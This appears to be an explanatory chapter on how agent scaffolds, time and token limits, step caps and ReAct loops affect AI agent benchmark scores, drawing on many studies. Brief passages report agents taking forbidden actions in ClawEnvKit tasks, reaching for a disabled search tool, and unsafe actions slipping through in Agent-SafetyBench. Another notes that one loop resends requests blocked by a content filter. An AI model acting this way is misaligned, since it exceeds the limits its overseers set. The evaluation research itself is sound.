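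The right multiple depends on the benchmark. A hard limit of 3x suited Terminal-Bench 2.0 with Anthropic's model, but it might be wasteful for small repairs and too tight for training a neural network. Peak memory ranged from 197 MB to 4 GB even among the repair tasks that Zheng and colleagues measured.

Limits set above what the reference solution needs may also be too low for an agent, which has to find its own solution and may try several resource-intensive ideas first. Buchanan and colleagues changed only the limits on three Terminal-Bench tasks. Average success rose from 75.0% to 86.7% on one, but only from 15.0% to 18.3% on gpt2-codegolf and from 8.3% to 10.0% on torch-pipeline-parallelism. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) lists these last two among a handful of tasks that agents repeatedly failed to finish in time but solved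 reliably without memory or time limits.

### Time limits and slow servers

The time counted against a run's limit includes delays the agent doesn't cause, such as waiting for a busy model service. On the date task, suppose each step takes 10 seconds to get the model's reply and 5 seconds to run a command. Fifty steps take 12.5 minutes, well within the 20-minute limit. If the service is busy and each reply takes 25 seconds, the same 50 steps need 25 minutes, and the evaluation harness stops the agent after step 40.

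Gupta and colleagues found that slow replies and repeated requests used up time in this way. They also noticed that runs on the same machine share its network connection, so each one downloads packages more slowly. Anthropic has seen success rates vary with the time of day, probably because of traffic on the model's service, but it has not measured the effect. It suggests testing at several times and on several days. Evaluators can also run fewer tasks at once, log waiting time separately and pause the time limit while the scaffold retries a failed request.

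Gupta and colleagues ran each of 13 commercial models on Terminal-Bench 2.0 five times with the benchmark's normal limits and five times with no limits on memory or the agent's time. The table gives five of the results.

| Model | With limits (%) | Without limits (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9 | 83.1 | +9.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41.6 | 43.4 | +1.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7 | 74.6 | +11.9 |
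| GPT-5.4 | 72.6 | 79.1 | +6.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1 | 76.0 | +3.9 |

Gupta and colleagues summarise the gain as 5 to 10 points, but it ranged from less than 1 point to almost 12. GPT-5.4 led GPT-5.2 by 9.9 points with the limits and by 4.5 without them. Each score has a margin of error of roughly 4 points, so the exact gaps are uncertain. The experiment removed both limits at once, so their separate effects are unknown.

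Buchanan and colleagues raised the time limit on Terminal-Bench 2.1 to as much as 32 times its normal value and changed nothing else. With the normal limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's simple standard scaffold. The longer limit closed most of that gap. For the smaller GPT-5.4 mini, it reduced the gap from 30 points to 5. Most of Codex's apparent advantage therefore came from working faster. Extending the longest task limit 32 times allows more than four days, so this method is useful for diagnosing a gap but impractical for routine evaluation.

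A time limit can also change a run that never reaches it. Cole and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had either four or eight hours for the same engineering tasks. When told eight hours, it scored 14.3 points higher on designing an aircraft and 7.1 points higher on forecasting storm surges than when told four, although about four-fifths of the eight-hour runs finished within four hours. The model read its deadline early and paced its work to fit. GLM-5.3 worked the same hours on the aircraft and scored the same whether it was told eight hours or sixteen. The run specification should therefore record both the limit and what the agent was told about it.

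The evaluator must also decide how to treat work that is unfinished at the deadline. Dan and colleagues stopped each agent after about 50 minutes and graded whatever edits it had made. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit in 78 of 642 runs, and 65 of those passed. Its score was 94.9%, but would have been about 84.7% if every timeout had counted as a failure. *TML-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of data-science competitions, uses the stricter rule and records a timeout even if the agent has already saved a submission. Either rule is reasonable, but scores from one are not comparable with scores from the other.

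### Timeouts for single commands

Most scaffolds also limit how long one command may run. In Dan and colleagues' comparison of three scaffolds, mini-swe-agent killed every command after 30 seconds, while Pi and OpenCode set no limit. Agents using mini-swe-agent started longer jobs in the background and spent some of their time waiting for them. An agent that doesn't run a slow test suite in the background may treat it as broken when it times out. The scaffold can help by returning the output produced so far and reporting the timeout, as Gupta and colleagues' scaffold does.

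A grader that runs many commands can exceed its total time limit even if each command has a short timeout. *PBT-Bench* (2026), which tests whether agents can write tests that expose bugs, allowed the grader 30 seconds for each test command and 1,800 seconds in total. One agent wrote 96 tests, and enough of them reached the 30-second limit to use up the total. The grader recorded all four of that run's bugs as not found. This happened in only one of 4,800 runs, but an evaluator can prevent it by setting the total limit to at least the timeout for each command multiplied by the largest number of commands the grader might run.

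### Step caps

A step cap limits the number of times the agent loop can repeat. Unlike a time limit, it does not penalise a model for a slow server. UniACE's 20-step cap accounted for about a third of GPT-5-mini's failures and 24.5% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. Timeouts and running out of room for the conversation history each accounted for less than 5% of any model's failures, so the step cap was by far the most important limit in those tests. Zhu, Li and colleagues attribute the step-cap failures to the models' difficulty in finishing long tasks, but some tasks may have needed more than 20 steps.

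Evaluators also have to define a step. Zhu, Li and colleagues define it as one complete cycle of the agent loop. On a set of telephone-support tasks, they report averages of 32.9 steps for GPT-5-mini and 34.6 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Both averages exceed the cap of 20, so the steps and the cap must be counted differently. The cap may apply separately to parts of a conversation, but readers can't be sure. *A²E* allowed 30 turns on benchmarks from the same family.

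A step cap also favors agents that do more in each step. If the scaffold accepts several shell commands at once, an agent can repair a file and run the tests in one step instead of two. Gupta and colleagues found that batching commands helped Gemini and Grok, while Claude spent more effort reasoning between actions. Allowing batching under a fixed step cap would therefore help some models more than others.

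### Token budgets

A token budget limits how much text the model reads and writes during a run. In the joint exercise by government institutes, Seah and colleagues found that doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens made almost no difference to the success rate, even though Model E hit the limit in about 81% of its failed attempts at the Cybench puzzles. Both models made most of their gains before 1 million tokens.

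Seah and colleagues also estimated how the models would have done with smaller budgets, without running them again. For a budget of B tokens, they calculated:

S(B) = (successful runs that used at most B tokens) ÷ (all runs)

Suppose six of ten runs succeed, using 100,000, 150,000, 200,000, 300,000, 500,000 and 900,000 tokens. Four of those successes fit within a budget of 400,000 tokens, so the estimated success rate at that budget is 40%. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) applies the same method to security agents, with budgets in dollars, tokens and tool calls.

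The calculation takes little compute, but it assumes that an agent with a smaller budget would have taken the same actions. The experiments with Claude Opus 5.5 make that doubtful for any agent that is told its limit. The method also can't estimate results for budgets larger than the original one.

A token budget that is sufficient for one benchmark can be too small for another. Claude Fable 5.2 used an average of 211 million tokens per attempt on Cole and colleagues' long engineering tasks, more than 40 times the larger limit in the joint exercise.

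### Whether the limit caused the failure

The number of runs that hit a limit overstates how many failed because of it, since failing runs tend to last longer. Dan and colleagues found that the median failed run wrote 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the median successful run with the same model and scaffold. An agent that keeps repeating the same steps will eventually reach any limit. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Buchanan and colleagues found that more than half of failed runs ended in a timeout, but that figure alone does not show how many would have succeeded with more time.

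The most direct way to check whether a limit caused a poor result is to let the stopped run continue. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents had 5 million tokens to build a cheap, reusable solution to a large batch of problems. Agents chose to end 39 of the 60 runs. The researchers let runs that had exhausted the budget continue, still stating the limit but no longer enforcing it. Some agents improved substantially and others did not, so the limit had caused some of the poor results, while other runs were already failing when it stopped them.

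An evaluator who can't continue a stopped run can repeat the task with a higher limit, but this needs a control because some runs might succeed on a second attempt anyway. Suppose 20 runs of a task time out after 20 minutes without passing, and 11 succeed when repeated with a 60-minute limit. If 4 of another 20 attempts succeed with the original 20-minute limit, the extra time explains roughly 7 of the 11 successes.

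The same problem affects any rule that repeats only failed runs. In their comparison of scaffolds, Dan and colleagues retried once every run that had not passed and had either hit the time limit or stopped because of an infrastructure failure. Fewer runs shared the machinery during the retries. They applied the same rule to every combination of model and scaffold, but a slow agent hits the time limit more often, so it gets more retries.

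When there is no money for repeat runs, the records of a run can help show whether its limit was too low. More time would probably have helped an agent that was fixing its last failing test when the clock ran out, but not one that had spent an hour rerunning the same command. In a benchmark of cyberattack investigations, *Beyond Success Rate* found that extra spending often went to more searches after the agent had missed the crucial piece of evidence, so a higher limit would not have helped much in those runs.

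Some agents also stop much too early. In *Agent in a Bottle*, one agent concluded that its batch contained 49 problems, when the batch actually had millions. It answered those 49 and declared the task complete with nearly 4.95 million of its 5 million tokens left.

### Equal time, equal tokens or equal cost

An evaluator might give agents equal time, equal tokens or equal money to compare them fairly. The choice of limit can change which model leads. Cole and colleagues ran six models at limits from 1/128 of each task's normal time up to the full amount. GPT-6 Astra led Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to one-eighth. The two were level at a quarter, and Fable 5.2 led by 10 points at the full limit.

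Astra scored highest at every token count its runs reached, but when models were compared at equal cost, the cheaper GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest from about $0.33 to $50 per attempt. Tokens are a poor substitute for cost in this comparison. At the full time limit, Astra used 89 million tokens and cost $235 per attempt, while Fable 5.2 used 211 million and cost $105.

Giving each agent equal time suits a buyer who is waiting for the result, but it counts the speed of the model's servers as part of the agent's performance. Equal token limits remove server speed from the comparison, but models divide text into tokens differently, so a million tokens covers more text for some models than for others. Equal cost is probably most useful to a company paying the bill, although the ranking can change when a provider changes its prices. Cole and colleagues' figures also leave out the cost of hardware,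 which included a graphics processor on seven of the 26 tasks.

Time and cost are usually the relevant budgets for a claim about a product, while a claim about a model is better tested with a token budget and enough time that slow servers rarely end a run. Buchanan and colleagues rightly call any single fixed budget arbitrary, and recommend checking how far the results depend on it. *TML-Bench* does this by testing every agent with limits of 240, 600 and 1,200 seconds and treating each limit as a separate condition. An agent that quickly produces a decent first model may be the better choice at 240 seconds but the worse one at 1,200.

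## How the reason-and-act loop works

The effect of a step cap or a token budget depends on how the agent loop works. Most designs follow ReAct, a 2022 method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent*, the guide to the Inspect program's built-in agent loop, calls ReAct the most common architecture in agent frameworks and recommends it as the baseline for judging more complex agents.

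### From worked examples to trained models

Earlier researchers had mostly studied reasoning and acting separately. In chain-of-thought prompting, a model writes out its reasoning before answering but cannot look anything up. In other systems, a model chose actions without writing out any reasoning. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) had one model both write out its reasoning and choose actions.

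In their notation, an agent chooses each action from a set A, based on a context that holds its earlier actions and observations. ReAct enlarges the set:

Â = A ∪ L

L is the set of all possible pieces of text, and an item from L is called a thought. A thought is added to the context, where the model can read it before choosing its next action, but it doesn't change the environment or return an observation. On the date task, running the tests is an action, while "the function needs to handle month names" is a thought.

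The team mainly used Google's PaLM-540B model, without training it further. Their prompts included worked examples in which people had written down their thoughts and actions. They used six examples for HotpotQA, a set of questions that each draw on at least two Wikipedia passages, and three for FEVER, in which the model decides whether Wikipedia supports a claim. The model could search for an article, look up a phrase in it or finish with an answer.

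| Method | HotpotQA (%) | FEVER (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning only | 29.4 | 56.3 |
| Reasoning only, most common of 21 answers | 33.4 | 60.4 |
| Acting only | 25.7 | 58.9 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 |
| Best combination of ReAct and the 21-answer method | 35.1 | 64.6 |

ReAct, which adds thoughts to actions, scored about 2 points higher than acting alone on both HotpotQA and FEVER. Compared with reasoning alone, it scored 4.6 points higher on FEVER but 2.0 points lower on HotpotQA. The gains were larger on two interactive tests, the household text game ALFWorld and the simulated shop WebShop. Given only one or two worked examples, ReAct beat the success rates of earlier systems trained on thousands of tasks by 34 percentage points on ALFWorld and 10 on WebShop.

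Yao and colleagues also read 50 failed HotpotQA attempts each from ReAct and from reasoning alone. Invented facts accounted for 56% of the failures with reasoning alone and none with ReAct, but ReAct made more reasoning errors (47% against 16%). Often the model got stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. Newer models still do this. In UniACE's tests on lateral-thinking puzzles, Zhu, Li and colleagues found that Gemini-3-Flash kept returning to ideas it had already tried in some runs. It also read 34 times as many tokens as GPT-5-mini for a similar score.

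*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) disputes the original explanation for ReAct's gains. Based on experiments on tasks such as ALFWorld, it attributes the performance to the close resemblance between the worked examples and the test tasks rather than to the mixing of thoughts and actions. Trivial changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, could alter the results. This criticism matters for any scaffold whose prompt contains worked examples, but it applies less to the loop itself, since an agent repairing code has to see the test results before it can respond to them.

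Developers now rely less on such examples because they train models to work in a loop. The ReAct team had already tried this on a small scale. With smaller versions of PaLM, ReAct did worst of four methods on HotpotQA when the models were only prompted, but best after they were trained on 3,000 successful runs. *Devstral* (2025) describes a 24-billion-parameter coding model trained on data that alternates between reasoning and actions in a coding environment. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports that developers increasingly train planning, tool use and error recovery into the model, although it still needs a scaffold.

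The original ReAct program extracted commands, such as searches, from the model's ordinary text. Today a scaffold usually sends the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and named parameters. The model replies with a structured tool call, such as one naming the shell tool and giving the command as its argument. The scaffold can check that the call is complete before running it.

### Four turns of the date task

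A basic loop fits in a few lines of pseudocode:

```
history = system prompt + task
repeat:
    context = history, shortened if it is too long
    reply = model(context, tool descriptions)
    add reply to history
    action = read_action(reply)
    if action is missing or malformed:
        add a reminder or an error message to history
    else if action is "submit":
        stop
    else if the rules forbid action:
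        add a refusal to history
    else:
        output = run(action, timeout)
        add shorten(output) to history
    if the run has reached a limit on steps, tokens or time:
        stop
```

A capable agent could finish the date task in four turns:

| Turn | What the model sees | What it requests | What the scaffold adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system prompt, the descriptions of the three tools and the task | A shell command that runs the tests and prints the date function | Eleven passes, one failure on "7 March 2026", and the code, which tries only one format |
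| 2 | All of the above, including its own request | An edit that tries a second format if the first fails | Confirmation that the file has changed |
| 3 | All of the above | The tests again | Twelve passes |
| 4 | All of the above | Submission | Nothing, because the loop ends and grading begins |

The model keeps no memory between calls, so the scaffold sends the whole history each time. The number of tokens read therefore grows faster than the number of turns. If the first context has P tokens and each turn adds d more, the model reads this many tokens over N turns:

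N × P + d × N × (N − 1) ÷ 2

With P = 2,000 and d = 500, four turns use 11,000 tokens and 36 turns use 387,000. The 37th turn would exceed the date task's 400,000-token budget, so the agent could not use all 50 permitted steps. A scaffold that shortened the history would let the agent take more steps.

### Settings that the evaluator has to fix

The evaluator has to make a choice at every line of the pseudocode, and can often tell from the records of a run when a setting is wrong.

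| Setting | Choice on the date task | Sign of a bad choice in the record |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt wording | Whether to tell the agent to run all the tests before submitting | Agents submit untested edits, or give up in words taken from the prompt |
| Action format | A structured tool call, or a command inside ordinary text | Replies contain sensible commands that the scaffold could not read |
| Output truncation | How much of a long test log to keep, and from which end | The agent repeats a command to find the part that was cut |
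| Malformed calls | Repair the call, return an error or end the run | The same error appears many times in a row, or one slip ends the run |
| Retries | How often to repeat a failed or refused request to the model, and whether repeats count as steps | Long gaps between steps, or runs that end in a service error |
| Context compression | When to drop or summarise old steps | The agent rereads files, or forgets that the old format must still work |
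| No action requested | End the run, or urge the model to continue | The last message announces a test that never runs |
| Submission | A tool, an agreed marker or simply stopping | A correct repair sits in the workspace but the agent never submitted it |
| Cut-off | Which limits apply, and whether to grade unfinished edits | The last action comes halfway through an obvious repair |

A case study in UniACE suggests that the prompt and the surrounding loop can affect whether an agent finds an answer. Zhu, Li and colleagues gave Gemini-2.5-Flash the same BFCL Web Search question in the benchmark's original scaffold and in UniACE, using the same search tools on the live web. The question asked for the current headmistress of a football coach's old school. In the original scaffold, the agent found a page about the coach but stopped after three of its 20 allowed steps and answered "I do not know",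 the exact words the prompt prescribed for an agent without an answer. In UniACE, the agent continued and found the right name in five steps, or in eight when the search results came without extracts.

The worked example in UniACE's prompt resembles this question, and critics have attributed ReAct's gains to this kind of resemblance. But the two scaffolds also stored the history, reported errors and ended runs differently, so one question is not enough to tell which difference mattered.

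The action format can change a score even when the model's decisions are sound. GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 26.6 points higher on a set of database tasks in UniACE than in the original text-based scaffold. Judging by the records, most of the gain came from fewer replies that the scaffold could not parse. Structured calls do not eliminate such failures. In UniACE's main experiments, unparseable replies still accounted for 37.8% of DeepSeek-V3.2's failure labels and 16.9% of Gemini-3-Flash's.

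Unreadable actions can also make an agent look safer than it is. When Zhu, Li and colleagues moved Agent-SafetyBench, a test of unsafe behaviour, into UniACE, Llama-3.1-70B's safety score fell from 31.2% to 21.0% and Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 37.3% to 22.9%. They suggest, based on the records, that the new format let more actions run, including unsafe ones that would previously have failed.

After a failed action, UniACE returns the error, tells the model not to repeat it and, after several tries, suggests a completely different approach. Even with such a message, the agent may not finish the job. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan et al., 2026) compared seven scaffolds on realistic office and software tasks and found runs in which the agent corrected a faulty tool call but still left the work incomplete. An evaluator who counts only the corrected calls would overestimate how well the scaffold recovers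 from errors.

Compaction can make an agent's record misleading. By default, an Inspect run ends when the history fills the model's context window, the most text it can read at once. Evaluators can instead turn on compaction, which removes or summarises older material and, according to UK AISI, normally starts when the window is 90% full. The agent's stored history stays complete, but the model reads only the compacted version. A reviewer who finds the bug report in the stored history might conclude that the agent ignored it, when the model could no longer see it. Evaluators should therefore also save the context sent to the model at each call.

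Inspect's simpler alternative, truncation, cuts the conversation by about 30% whenever it grows too long. This can prevent a message limit from taking effect, because removing old messages keeps the total below the limit. *Harness-Bench* lets each scaffold choose its method once the input exceeds 200,000 tokens. That is reasonable for comparing scaffolds, but it would add another difference between runs in a comparison of models.

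### Loops that evaluators use as baselines

Inspect's standard loop runs until the model calls a submit tool. If a reply contains no tool call, Inspect sends a message urging the model to take the next step or submit. UK AISI added this message because models sometimes announce a tool call and then fail to make it. If an evaluator removes the submit tool, the first reply without a tool call ends the run by default. On the date task, an agent that wrote "Now I will run the tests" without calling a tool would get another chance in the loop with the submit tool, but not in the default loop without it.

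The same loop can allow several submissions. Inspect grades each one and lets the agent try again if it was wrong. The guide's example, an agent for cybersecurity puzzles, gets three attempts. UK AISI points out that engineers also try several fixes with feedback from tests. But a success rate with three graded attempts is not comparable with one from a single attempt, because the agent gets feedback from the grader between attempts.

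Other defaults differ between loops even within Inspect. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.agent* documents a loop called deepagent, which adds memory, planning and helper agents to the standard loop. By default, deepagent repeats a request up to three times if a content filter blocks it, and it compresses long histories. The standard loop does neither unless the evaluator enables it. An evaluator who switched from the standard loop to deepagent to test the value of planning would therefore also change how the agent handles blocked requests and long histories.

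Mini-swe-agent, the scaffold that cut commands off after 30 seconds in Dan and colleagues' comparison, is much simpler. Its main part is about 100 lines of Python, written by the team that built SWE-agent, an earlier and larger coding scaffold. Its only tool is the Bash shell. Each command runs in a new process, so if the agent changes folder in one command, the next starts back in the original folder. The scaffold adds every step to one list of messages and sends the model the whole list, so the record contains exactly what the model saw.

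To submit, the agent runs a command whose output starts with an agreed marker. In the first version of mini-swe-agent, a malformed reply or a command that timed out produced an error message and the loop continued, while reaching the cost or step limit ended the run (Gulati, 2025, *Notes on mini-swe-agent*).

The SWE-bench team uses mini-swe-agent for its Bash Only leaderboard, which is meant to compare models rather than complete agents. Every model gets the same configuration, with a temperature of 0 if it accepts that setting. The team makes general fixes and clarifies the prompt but does not tune the scaffold for higher scores. Each result has a version number.

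The version matters because the scaffold has changed, and the name "mini-swe-agent" alone does not specify the action format or the timeout. According to a SWE-bench (2025) post, mini-swe-agent did not use the models' tool-calling interface. EvalScope, a testing program whose loop copies mini-swe-agent's current settings, uses structured tool calls by default, with the older text format as an option. It also allows each command 60 seconds, twice as long as in Dan and colleagues' comparison.

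UniACE's shared scaffold gives the model more guidance. Its prompts come from smolagents, an open-source library for building agents. Between turns, a separate planning prompt has the model list the known facts, the information still needed and the number of steps remaining. The scaffold runs tool calls one at a time, and the agent finishes by calling a final-answer tool.

Baek, Noh and colleagues describe two more loops in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea built them independently for the same 12 tasks, which include arranging meetings and handling refunds. The agents use email, calendars, databases and similar services. In both loops, the agent reasons, calls a tool and reads the result, then repeats these steps until it completes the task or reaches a resource limit. A second language model plays the user.

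The Korean agent has to call a special tool to ask the user anything, while Singapore's scaffold alternates between the agent and the user. An agent that writes a question without calling a tool would presumably get an answer in Singapore's loop but not in Korea's. The institutes kept such differences to see whether the same problems with sensitive data would appear under different conditions. None of the three agents they tested completed every task both correctly and safely. The simulated user also caused problems, such as reversing roles with the agent in some runs.

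In their basic form, all these loops give one model the result of each action before it chooses the next. They differ mostly in what they do when something goes wrong or the model stops acting. Readers can't learn these differences from a short label such as "ReAct agent".

### The effect of one changed instruction

Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, measured the effect of changing one instruction about stopping in an agent built on OpenAI's Codex. The baseline instruction was "Continue working until you have completed your task." In the stop-and-report version, the agent was to continue only while it was confident and, if it met a problem or was unsure, to "stop and report it back to me before taking further action".

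Nobody read the reports. Whenever the agent stopped early, a short script reminded it of the goal, suggested rereading the task description if necessary and repeated the instruction, but gave no advice about the task. If the agent stopped again without acting, the script sent a stronger reminder, then shut down if the next reply was also idle. A recovery program could restart it up to ten times. The baseline version used the same script and reminders, so the two versions differed only in when the prompt encouraged the agent to stop.

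Rodionov developed the new instruction on ARC-AGI-3, a set of 25 visual games whose rules the agent has to discover, then tested both versions on two other benchmarks. The ARC-AGI-3 scores below are higher when the agent completes levels in fewer actions. Costs are estimates based on token use.

| Model and reasoning setting | ARC-AGI-3, baseline (%) | ARC-AGI-3, stop-and-report (%) | Change in ARC-AGI-3 cost | Change on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (points) |
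|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6 | 34.9 | +52% | +0.9 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5 | 52.4 | +25% | +0.9 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, extra high | 70.8 | 77.3 | +2% | +2.3 |
| GPT-5.6-sol, maximum | 89.6 | 91.0 | +17% | −1.5 |

In the other benchmark, AGI Maze, the agent navigates grid labyrinths. Stop-and-report scored higher in seven of eight comparisons there, by up to 5.2 points, and 0.2 points lower in the eighth. If the instruction made no difference, stop-and-report would score higher in seven or more of the eight comparisons only about 3.5% of the time. A real effect is therefore likely in these games, and Rodionov had not used AGI Maze to choose the instruction's wording. The Terminal-Bench results are too small and mixed to show an effect in either direction.

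Most averages come from three passes through a benchmark, but five come from only two passes. Rodionov had switched off Codex's web search, but a second search tool was still available through a feature called Apps. Agents tried to use it in 15 of 8,424 runs, so Rodionov discarded the five passes that contained those attempts.

The scores alone do not show why the instruction helped. Stopping may have led the agent to reread information it had neglected. It may also simply have led it to reason more, since stop-and-report cost more in every ARC-AGI-3 and AGI Maze comparison. Rodionov did not compare the versions at equal cost and leaves both explanations open.

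The benefit also depends on the script that restarts the agent. Inspect's standard loop would do much the same thing by urging the agent to continue. But if an evaluator copied only the prompt into a loop that ends when the model requests no action, the same instruction would end the run at the agent's first serious doubt, and scores would probably fall.

In a third version, Rodionov had the script restart games, and the prompt forbade the agent to restart them itself. The ARC-AGI-3 task description already told the agent to restart a game after losing it, so the agent learned no new rule, but scores still rose by another 2.4 to 11.1 points above stop-and-report. For GPT-5.5 at the high setting, the cost nearly tripled.

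## Choosing between one common loop and each model's own

Rodionov moved scores by several points by changing one instruction. Two complete scaffolds differ in many such settings, so an evaluator comparing models has to decide which scaffold each model will use. The three basic designs are to run every model in one common loop, to run each model in the scaffold its developer supplies, and to run every model in several scaffolds.

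The three designs can give different answers even when the models and tasks are the same. In *Finding the Right Fit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) ran five models in four scaffolds that accept models from any company: OpenHands, DeepSeek Harness, Pi and openJiuwen. They also ran Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra in Codex. They tested each pairing on three benchmarks, which made 66 configurations. The table shows how Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra did on 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.

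| Scaffold | Claude Opus 5 (%) | GPT-6 Astra (%) | Claude's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenHands | 57.1 | 49.2 | +7.9 |
| DeepSeek Harness | 34.9 | 52.4 | −17.5 |
| Pi | 30.2 | 60.3 | −30.2 |
| openJiuwen | 41.3 | 54.0 | −12.7 |
| Developer's own | 49.2 | 55.6 | −6.3 |

Which model came out ahead depended on the common loop. Claude led with OpenHands, while Astra led by 30 points with Pi. With each model in its developer's scaffold, Astra led by about 6 points. Averaged over the four shared scaffolds, Astra led 54.0% to 40.9%.

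Each design supports a different claim:

- A common loop supports a claim about models, but only inside that loop. The evaluator cannot tell from one loop whether the ranking would hold in another.
- Developers' own scaffolds support a claim about products.
- Crossing models with scaffolds shows how far a ranking of models survives a change of scaffold, and which combination does best. It also multiplies the number of runs.

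Chance also affects the table, because Li, Zhou and colleagues counted only one run per task. Claude's lead in OpenHands was five tasks out of 63, or about 8 points. If each attempt had about a 50% chance of success, the difference between two such scores would have a standard deviation of about 9 points, so a second run could easily erase that lead. The 30-point gap in Pi is much too large for a second run to erase so easily. The scaffold therefore almost certainly changed the size of the gap between the models, but it is less certain that Claude is the better model in OpenHands.

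### Evidence of large effects

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public comparison of agents, was an early attempt to vary models, scaffolds and benchmarks together. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) reports 21,730 runs of 9 models on 9 benchmarks, which cost about $40,000. It compares scaffolds on only some of the benchmarks. A scaffold written for the benchmark beat a general-purpose one in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, and in 11 of 12 on SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified. The general-purpose scaffold was cheaper in 20 of these 24 comparisons.

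Zhang, Xu and colleagues cite leaderboard results in which some models scored far lower with the general scaffold than with the specialised one. On SWE-bench Verified Mini, GPT-5 fell from 46% to 12% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 68% to 34%, so each model solved 17 fewer of the 50 tasks.

On Online Mind2Web, a test of using websites, the better scaffold depended on the model's developer. Claude models scored higher in Browser-Use, which automates a browser, and OpenAI's models scored higher in SeeAct, which works from screenshots. Kapoor and colleagues also report that a setup with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 on this benchmark and one with GPT-5 cost $171, for scores two points apart. Because the models differed, the comparison doesn't show how much of the cost difference came from the scaffold.

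Claude Opus 4.5's rise from 45.9% to 55.4% on SWE-bench Pro, mentioned earlier, is weaker evidence than a matched experiment would be. Zhang, Xu and colleagues took both figures from a leaderboard published by the company Morph, and other conditions may have differed between the two tests.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also ran their own matched experiment, testing three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs per task.

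| Model | Minimal scaffold (%) | Improved scaffold (%) | Full scaffold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Changing the scaffold moved a model's score by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model within one scaffold moved it by 2.5 to 5. The variance due to scaffolds was 7.8 times the variance due to models, in large part because the team chose models that were close together on a coding leaderboard and built scaffolds that ranged from weak to strong. Including a much weaker model and leaving out the minimal scaffold would have made the ratio smaller.

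They also make nine comparisons of how two models rank in two scaffolds, and count six in which the order reversed. Three of those six reversals depend on a lead of half a percentage point, which is one success in 200 attempts.

UniACE's common scaffold raised some scores and lowered others. The 26.6-point rise for GPT-3.5-Turbo on database tasks, described earlier, was among the largest gains. On τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 lost 23.8 points in the airline part, 35.5 in retail and 11.1 in telecoms.

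On the retail part of the older τ-bench, two models changed places:

| Model | Score the benchmark reported (%) | Score in UniACE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 61.2 | 28.7 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.0 | 55.7 |

After reading the records, Zhu, Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-Turbo more often wrote short tool calls that the scaffold could run immediately. Both models are years old, and a current model would be less likely to get the format of a tool call wrong. The first column comes from the benchmark's published results, not from new runs under matched conditions, so differences in model version, simulated customer or step limit could explain part of the reversal.

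*ClawEnvKit* (Li, Li et al., 2026) generated 1,040 tasks involving simulated services such as email, and ran the same model, Claude Haiku 4.5, in a bare ReAct loop and eight fuller scaffolds. The bare loop scored 53.3, Claude Code scored 67.0, and NemoClaw scored highest with 69.0. The paper states that every fuller scaffold beat the bare loop, but its results put PicoClaw at 53.2.

The gain came from completing more of the work, but NemoClaw, the best scaffold, did worse on safety than the bare loop. The agent did something forbidden on about 5% of tasks in the bare loop and 12.5% in NemoClaw, and those tasks scored zero. The experiment used only one model, so it can't show whether the scaffolds would change a ranking of models. If NemoClaw raised every model's score by 15.7 points, the ranking would stay the same.

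In the 66-configuration study, scaffolds helped some models more than others. Kimi K3 did best in openJiuwen on all three benchmarks, by 5.6 to 11.1 points over its next-best scaffold. For the other four models, the best scaffold varied by benchmark. Cost also varied by scaffold. On Terminal-Bench 4, GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in Pi and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, and scored 8 points higher in Pi.

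Li, Zhou and colleagues traced some of the differences to particular defaults. Pi sets no time limit on a command, and 34 of its runs on two benchmarks hung on their final command. Astra usually set its own limits, which may be why it did well there. In one matched pair of runs, Kimi K3 started an image editor in a way that left it waiting for input. The run in Pi sat idle until its 40-minute deadline, but in openJiuwen the command timed out after five minutes, and the model identified the problem and passed the task.

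Other evaluators might treat part of the study's scaffold effect as infrastructure failure. In 25 of Kimi K3's 62 Pi runs on Terminal-Bench 4, an error in the model provider's data stream cut off a reply. Li, Zhou and colleagues scored these runs as failures, reasoning that a scaffold should recover from such errors. An evaluator who repeated those runs would probably have found a smaller gap between Pi and openJiuwen.

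### Evidence of small effects

Dan and colleagues found much smaller differences when they compared three scaffolds on SWE-Bench Pro V2, using three open-weight models and 642 tasks.

| Model | mini-swe-agent (%) | Pi (%) | OpenCode (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

The researchers then calculated how much of the variation in whether runs succeeded each factor explained. The task accounted for 31.7%, the model for 2.65% and the scaffold for 0.29%. The tendency of particular models to do better in particular scaffolds accounted for another 0.36%. The remaining 65% was variation from run to run on the same task.

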